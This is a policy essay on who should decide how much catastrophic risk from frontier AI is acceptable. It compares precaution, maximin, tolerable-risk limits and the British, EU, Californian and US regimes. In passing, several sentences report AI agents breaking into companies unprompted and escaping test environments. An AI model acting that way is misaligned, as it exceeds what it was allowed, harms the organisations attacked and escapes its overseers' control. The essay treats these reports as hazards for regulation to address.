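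Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who oversaw regulation in the Obama White House, argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle is self-defeating because every option carries some risk, including a ban. A government that blocks a medical AI because it might help terrorists also risks the deaths of patients the AI would have saved. Applied consistently, the principle would forbid both approving the AI and blocking it.

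Defenders of precaution can reply that a government can lift a delay, but it can't withdraw an open-weight model or undo an extinction. Waiting also gives people time to learn about the risks. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who showed that a society may do best to adopt a transformative technology gradually if its harms are uncertain and the people adopting it don't bear all of them. This result gives moderate precaution a basis in ordinary economics, though it supports slow adoption better than a ban.

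Maximin is a rule for decisions under uncertainty that selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of releasing a model is a pandemic and the worst result of a six-week wait is £44 billion in lost output, maximin favours waiting. The decision-maker doesn't need to know how likely the pandemic is.

This is also the rule's main weakness. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1975 that a person who followed maximin would turn down a much better job in another city if taking it required a flight, because the plane might crash.

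Sunstein accepts the objection for everyday choices but thinks maximin can be reasonable in rare cases where nobody can assign probabilities, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and avoiding it doesn't require giving up too much. Harsanyi's example fails the first condition because air passengers have excellent statistics on crashes. A short delay to a frontier model plausibly meets all three.

A permanent ban on frontier AI could also have a terrible worst case. For example, it might leave the world without a vaccine during a future pandemic. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The maximin rule favors the option with the least bad worst case, but it no longer gives a clear answer if both options could end in catastrophe. People then have to judge which catastrophe is likelier, which requires the probability estimates they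 had hoped to avoid.

### Limits on tolerable risk

Safety regulators often set a level of risk that they will not tolerate, then require companies to reduce any risk below that level. In 2001 guidance, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. HSE based the figure on a study of industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames. California's threshold for catastrophic AI risk uses a similar number of deaths but sets no frequency.

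Below the limit, a company must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adopting any safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This favours safety more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a company could refuse a measure that cost slightly more than it was worth.

The limit itself is stricter still. An accident that kills 50 people once in 5,000 years causes an expected 0.01 deaths a year, and cost-benefit analysis values preventing them at about £21,500. An analyst would therefore spend no more than that each year, while the HSE would not let a site exceed the limit whatever it cost to comply. Regulators are stricter partly because 50 deaths at once disturb the public much more than 50 separate ones, and partly because people who live next to a dangerous site bear most of the risk and receive little of the profit.

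Such a limit is difficult to apply to AI because it requires an estimate of how often a disaster would happen. Engineers at a chemical plant can combine decades of data on leaking valves and failed alarms, but nobody has similar data for a model released last month. The problem is worse for larger disasters. If regulators kept the expected number of deaths constant, a developer would have to show that an event killing 10 million people would happen less than once in a billion years, which no developer could do.

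A regulator could respond that developers are responsible for resolving this difficulty. Operators of hazardous sites have to make the case that their plants are safe, and a company that can't estimate the danger of its own product has a weak claim to release it. But if no developer could pass, the limit would amount to a ban, with all the problems of strong precaution. A more practical rule would set limits on things developers can measure, such as how often an agent breaks out of its test environment, and tighten them as the evidence improves.

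A second difficulty is that the HSE's limit applies to a single industrial site, while millions of people in many countries may use one model. Twenty sites that each just met the limit would together have such an accident about once in 250 years. A regulator would have to decide whether to apply the limit to each model, each company or the whole industry, and that choice would greatly affect how strict the rule is.

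Critics also object that a fixed limit ignores benefits. A model that finds new antibiotics would be held to the same limit as one that writes advertisements. The HSE replies that a tolerable risk is one people live with to secure certain benefits, so benefits already influence where officials set the limit. Officials could set a looser limit for medical research than for entertainment. Separate limits work for a factory with one product, but a frontier model can be used for both purposes, and its developer can't release one capability without the other.

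## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Britain's Health and Safety Executive can propose limits on the risk of fatal accidents at industrial sites because Parliament made it responsible for safety there, but no British body has the same responsibility for frontier AI. The companies that build the models currently mostly decide how much risk everyone else is exposed to, and governments have only begun to take over that decision.

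### What "acceptable" means

An acceptable risk is one that a responsible body has decided to tolerate, given the benefits and the cost of reducing it. It need not be small. About 1,600 people die on Britain's roads each year. Ministers could prevent many of those deaths with much lower speed limits, but voters want to get to work quickly.

Whoever decides how much risk of a rare catastrophe is acceptable has to specify how severe the event would be and how often it can be allowed to happen. Official assessments of frontier AI usually don't set such a limit. SB 53 specifies a number of casualties but no probability. Britain's risk register estimates severity and likelihood for the events it scores, but doesn't identify which scores are too high. The International AI Safety Report makes no recommendations. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes continuing disagreement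 about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them, which may explain some of the reluctance to set a limit.

Developers mostly use capability thresholds, such as Anthropic's two for chemical and biological weapons. Checking whether a model has crossed a threshold is easier than estimating the chance of an attack, but someone still has to judge whether the risk remaining after safeguards is tolerable. Anthropic made that judgement itself for Claude Mythos Preview.

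Even an honest company is badly placed to judge how much risk is acceptable, because it can lose only what it owns. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people, and that the company is worth £100 billion. At the value the British government puts on preventing a death, the public's expected loss is about £215 million. The company's shareholders can lose no more than the £100 billion, so their expected loss is £10 million, less than a twentieth of the public's.

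### Who sets the level today

| System | Who judges whether the risk is acceptable | Can a public body stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The developer, using criteria it writes under the Code of Practice | Yes; the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model |
| California | The developer, under a safety framework it writes and publishes | SB 53 gives no such power; the state can seek fines |
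| Britain | The developer; AISI tests models and advises ministers | No |
| US federal government | The developer, within a voluntary framework | Not under the framework, but the Commerce Department has used export controls |

Signatories to the EU Code sort each risk into tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, and write down which tiers they would accept. They promise to withhold a model or add safeguards if a risk exceeds the level they accept. Because each company sets its own limit, two companies with equally dangerous models could reach opposite decisions and both comply. The Commission can overrule a lax judgement, but only if it detects it.

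In California, a large developer must publish its framework and then follow it, or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. This gives developers a reason to set loose risk thresholds, which are easier to meet, because missing a threshold they set themselves breaks the law.

AISI's position is weaker still, because it depends on companies' goodwill. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a 2024 report in which the Commons science committee found that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models before release, although pre-release testing was meant to be a focus of its work. The MPs asked the next government to name any companies that had refused access.

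### The ten gaps

In September 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited four American companies to give evidence. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions, including whether firms should decide for themselves if their models are powerful enough to need independent testing.

The committee gave its own answer on 18 November, in *Guardrails for growth*. Decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", informed by researchers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in British arrangements, which fall into four groups:

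- **The limit itself.** Britain has no definitions of acceptable harm and no risk thresholds.
- **Information.** The government has no legal power to get access to models, and nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims. Developers don't have to produce safety evidence before release or report incidents afterwards, and whistleblowers have too little protection.
- **Control.** Companies face too few controls on how they train, contain and use models internally. Officials can't restrict or halt deployment, and there are too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.
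- **Redress.** People harmed by AI have inadequate ways to hold anyone liable.

The committee put the missing definitions first, and they are the most important gap because several of the other powers depend on them. If ministers could halt a model but had no stated limit on risk, they would either never use the power, for fear of losing in court, or use it whenever the headlines were bad enough. A threshold also needs other powers to be effective, because officials can't apply it to a model they can't see, and a company that disagrees with AISI's assessment can at present carry on.

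The MPs made recommendations on all ten gaps and proposed five approaches to use together: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. Their weaknesses differ, which is a reason to combine them. Criminal penalties deter fraudsters but do nothing about an AI agent that breaks into a company without being told to. A general duty to prevent harm covers dangers officials haven't thought of, but leaves a court to decide after the event how much prevention was enough.

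As the committee acknowledged, most of the leading models come from firms in the United States and China, which are outside British jurisdiction. A British power to halt deployment could prevent British offices from using a model, but couldn't stop a company from training it in Texas. It would also do almost nothing to prevent the use of an open-weight model already on the internet.

### Britain, from the Lords to the Manchester Compact

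In February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, the House of Lords (2024) Communications and Digital Committee argued in the opposite direction, saying that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high‑stakes AI safety". ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’* summarises the peers' view that fears for human existence were exaggerated, and that cyber attacks and child sexual exploitation mattered more in the near term.

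The peers based their case on benefits, arguing that Britain couldn't keep pace with its competitors or shape international norms without paying more attention to commercial opportunities and academic excellence. They also warned of regulatory capture, in which powerful companies get rules written to suit themselves.

Much of the peers' assessment has held up. They put cyber attacks near the top of their list of risks, and Britain is now dealing with them. No existential catastrophe has happened, so nothing has refuted their view of that risk. But they were weighing a danger that came mostly from people misusing chatbots, and by summer 2026 AI agents were breaking into real companies without being told to. Someone who fully agreed with the peers in 2024 could consistently want a different balance between risks and benefits now.

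For some time, ministers continued to argue that AI would bring growth. In January 2026, peers called for an international moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Baroness Lloyd, then a junior technology minister, replied that the best protection was for Britain to lead in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). In a June debate, one peer complained that the policy of waiting had led only to "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action", wasted opportunities and left harms unaddressed (Parallel Parliament). In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the government had concentrated on AI's benefits for growth, though it had taken important steps on national security.

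That month more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government said a ban was not the right approach. Narayan then said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill." He made the odd claim that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacks the power and data centres to build it and its copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model.

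*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers of the law firm CMS, who thought Narayan was overstating the position. A developer can train on licensed material, and one that copies without permission risks a civil claim from the owners, not a ban on training. Narayan's claim also overlooks that Britain's exposure comes mainly from models that companies build abroad and sell or release here.

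The official tone had changed by October. In a letter to the Commons committee's chair, Narayan (2026) had kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Narayan then told Parliament, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks they create. *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Burnham had already said governments must take the biggest decisions about AI.

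On 30 November, after receiving AISI's letter, Burnham set out four principles to MPs:

1. **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. **Transparency.** Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. **Independent verification.** Outside experts can check how developers manage the risks, perhaps from inside their laboratories.
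4. **AI for good.** Developers build for purposes such as science and medicine, and keep their models away from bad actors.

Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence, including protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

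In the transcript published by Byrne, Burnham told MPs he did not want to create a sense that "all is doom", and cited health research and productivity as areas where AI would bring huge gains within a decade. Byrne thought the four principles echoed his committee's report, and they do on transparency and outside checks. But none of them sets a tolerable level of risk, which is the first of the committee's ten gaps, or identifies who could stop a model that exceeded it.

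Ministers intend to seek international agreement before they introduce a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This makes sense, because an agreement could bind the countries where the developers are. It is also a convenient reason to delay domestic measures that need no other country's consent, such as compulsory incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

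The timetable is slow for this technology. According to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026), AISI will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, but the Manchester summit is not until November 2027. If the rate AISI has estimated holds, the hacking tasks that models can complete will be almost six times as long by then. Barker also reports that Narayan has advised people to open a second bank account in case of attacks. This is sensible, but it leaves people to protect themselves from a risk on which nobody has set a limit.

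### California gives up a limit

California nearly wrote an acceptable level of risk into law. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable harm. A judge would have had the final say on what counted as unreasonable. The term is vague, but courts regularly apply such standards.

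In his veto message, Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against curtailing innovation that serves the public good. He also argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

A year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which he said struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the industry thrive. He had objected that SB 1047 overlooked the risks of small models, but SB 53 also applies only to models trained with enormous computing power. The legislature dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Developers must now disclose how they handle catastrophic risk, but they can still release a model that a judge would have found to violate that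 ban.

Supporters of the change can argue that nobody in 2024 knew how to measure an unreasonable risk, and that compulsory disclosure will produce the evidence needed to set a limit later. That is a fair argument for a first law, but it gets weaker each year that nobody uses the evidence to set one.

### Europe delays its other rules

EU legislators have postponed some of the AI Act's duties, but not the ones for frontier models. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it delayed the duties for "high-risk" systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for uses such as recruitment, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

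The European Commission had justified the change mainly on grounds of cost. It said its wider package of digital reforms would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. It also said the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

Europe has delayed its rules on everyday harms while keeping those on catastrophic ones. A person wrongly rejected for a job by software will therefore wait longer for protection, even though this harm is already happening. The Lords committee of 2024 would probably have done the reverse, delaying the rules on catastrophic harms and keeping those on everyday ones.

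From 2 December 2026, the same amendment bans apps that make fake nude images of people. Legislators could easily set the acceptable risk from these apps at zero because hardly anyone defends their benefits, unlike those of general-purpose models.

### Washington holds back models without a published limit

American policy has changed the most. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025, and days later made it official policy to pursue American dominance in AI for the sake of prosperity and national security. The next month, Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", and that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

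In June 2026 Trump signed an order for a "voluntary framework" under which the government can examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may obtain, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

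The United States, whose leaders objected most loudly to AI regulation, has used a power that British ministers lack, and it has done so without publishing a standard. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported that the administration was still withholding information about the framework in early November. Developers can't design a model to meet a threshold they haven't seen, and voters can't tell whether officials are blocking models because they are dangerous or because the companies that make them are inconvenient.

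Members of Congress have proposed several alternatives, none of which is law. The table describes the main ones as they stood on 4 December. The first three descriptions are based on Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and the last is based on Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026).

| Proposal | Who would decide |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | A new regulator could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
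| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | A new regulator would have to approve each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, one Republican backer) | Government evaluators would work inside companies, and officials could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar) | Congress itself, by outlawing superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits |

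The Trahan and Schiff bills differ most in whether a model can be sold while its risks are uncertain. It can be if the regulator has to act to block it, but not if the regulator has to approve it first. Because the evidence on frontier AI is so poor, this default may matter more than any threshold in the bills.

The SAFE AI Act goes further than either, but most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in mid-2028.

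*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, comes closest to filling the gap that the British MPs put first. It starts from the premise that the same models could help cure deadly diseases or help someone build a biological weapon, and that companies currently decide how much protection is enough. It would have federal agencies and national laboratories define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control, and set required safeguards for each level, as the government already does for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. Officials would have six months to publish the levels, which is ambitious given that nuclear regulators had decades of operating data.

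### Microsoft asks for limits

Some of the companies now want governments to take over part of the decision. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also proposes legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, with rules that tighten as AI research becomes more autonomous. Microsoft argues that governments should prepare for capabilities "too consequential to remain subject to unilateral private decision-making or control". Legislators would authorise increasingly strict measures in advance, from extra tests to restrictions on computing power.

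Microsoft has a commercial interest in the outcome. It sells cloud computing, security software and AI products, and has a large stake in OpenAI. It can afford compliance teams that a start-up can't. Rules requiring each agent to have a verified identity, an owner and outside monitoring would also create demand for products that Microsoft sells. The Lords committee's warning about capture applies here. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made a similar charge against Anthropic, accusing it of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

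But a company with a stake in regulation can still be right about it. Microsoft's plan would also bind Microsoft, since computing providers would have to check who their large customers are and the tests would apply to any frontier model, including its own. The compulsory tests would cover only a few very large companies, whereas a company that only wanted to hurt small rivals would ask for paperwork from everyone. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly calls for governments to strengthen testing before deployment and help pace development.

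How companies behave under existing arrangements is better evidence of their sincerity than what they publish. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had good security reasons, but only a body with a legal right to the unredacted version could judge whether it did.

### Do safety and growth conflict?

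In evidence published by UK Parliament, Narayan questioned the habit of treating innovation and safety as a trade-off and, like the Commons committee, stressed trust. The blogger oliritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that regulating models costs less to administer than regulating the businesses that use them. For example, a regulator could ask the few companies that build models to make them resist attempts to get round their safeguards. They would only have to do this once, whereas several regulators would otherwise have to ask thousands of businesses. The Joint Committee on Human Rights made the related complaint that developers pass liability on to customers who have fewer resources and can't see the risks.

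On the other side, Vance and the Lords committee argued in different ways that rules cost money, slow down releases and drive talent elsewhere. A simple objection to the idea that safety is always profitable is that, if it were, companies would already be doing all of it.

An accident at one AI company damages trust in all of them, so a safety measure can be worth its cost to the industry even when it isn't worth it to the firm that pays. In such cases a rule requiring the measure helps growth, and firms may even welcome it if their rivals have to comply too.

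Other cases involve a real loss. When Anthropic withdrew its two models in June, customers went without them for 19 days, and some were presumably using them for useful work. Rules on open-weight models may stop a university laboratory from using a model that would never have hurt anyone. The question of how much risk is acceptable arises in these cases. A minister who insists that there is no trade-off can avoid setting an acceptable level of risk, because they never have to say how much growth the government would give up to avoid a disaster.

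### Politicians or experts?

Burnham said on 30 November that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. The best reason is that science alone can't determine how much risk is tolerable. In Jones's model, the answer depends heavily on how much people value extra income, and scientists are no better qualified than anyone else to settle that. The people who would die in a catastrophe also have a claim to be consulted, and they can vote out a government, unlike a laboratory.

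The case for letting experts decide is that politicians know little about AI, think about the next election, act late, and may abuse the power. The secret American framework shows what political discretion can look like without a published technical standard. An expert body could also adjust its tests every few months, while Parliament might take two years to amend a law.

Experts also have weaknesses as decision-makers. They disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, many have worked for AI companies or hope to, and their field attracts people who already think AI is either very dangerous or very promising. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, but they need the companies' cooperation to do their work, which would make it awkward for them to refuse a release.

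In Britain, Treasury ministers set the inflation target, currently 2%, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it. Each is accountable for its own decision. Responsibility for AI risk could be divided in a similar way. Parliament could decide the highest acceptable probability of a catastrophe of a given size and how much benefit it would give up, and AISI or a new regulator could turn those decisions into tests.

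The chance of an AI catastrophe is harder to measure than inflation, which statisticians can measure every month. Parliament would have to rely on rough substitutes, such as how often agents escape from tests. Even a rough limit on the risk would be an improvement, because voters could see it and argue about it.

### Does one country's caution help?

The most common argument against strict limits is that others will ignore them. If American companies wait, the argument goes, Chinese companies will catch up, and the world will get the same dangerous systems from a less trustworthy source. *AI Bill* (2026), from the British culture magazine Stanisland Magazine, quotes Trump responding to warnings about AI in September with "We're leading China in AI." Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, dismissed an essay by Anthropic's chief executive as "fearmongering".

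Whether the argument works depends on how the rival country responds, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose two countries each run a 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe this decade, independently of each other. The total risk is just under 4%. If one country cuts its own risk to 0.5%, the total falls to about 2.5%, a drop of more than a third, even though the other country did nothing. But if the other country takes the lead and grows careless, and its risk rises to 4%, the total reaches about 4.5%, which is higher than before.

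A rival might not simply race ahead. Followers learn from leaders, so slowing the leader may also slow its followers. OpenAI, for example, said in early 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Chinese officials also worry about losing control of AI, and regulators there already require security assessments of many public chatbots. According to Stanisland Magazine, President Xi Jinping has spoken of AI that will "always remain under human control", which is very close to Burnham's first principle. None of this shows that China would match an American pause, but it is reason to doubt the assumption that a rival would be reckless.

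The number of developers matters as well as the number of countries. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg pointed out that when any one of several actors can take a harmful step alone, the most optimistic one effectively decides for all. If ten developers each have a 90% chance of correctly judging a model too dangerous to release, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets it wrong. A shared limit would therefore help even if every developer meant well.

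This is the best argument for Burnham's compact, though the compact would be difficult to negotiate. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a report by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles. Countries would also have to check that others were complying, which would be harder for improvements in software than for large data centres, because data centres are hard to hide.

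Competition is a weaker excuse for avoiding regulation in Britain than in the United States, because Britain is not trying to build the leading model. It would lose little by requiring incident reports or access to models before British hospitals use them. But Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, could move work elsewhere, and a foreign developer could decide that a medium-sized market isn't worth the trouble and leave Britain with last year's model. Most offices and schools could tolerate that, but it would immediately hurt the people defending British networks against attacks that use the newer model.
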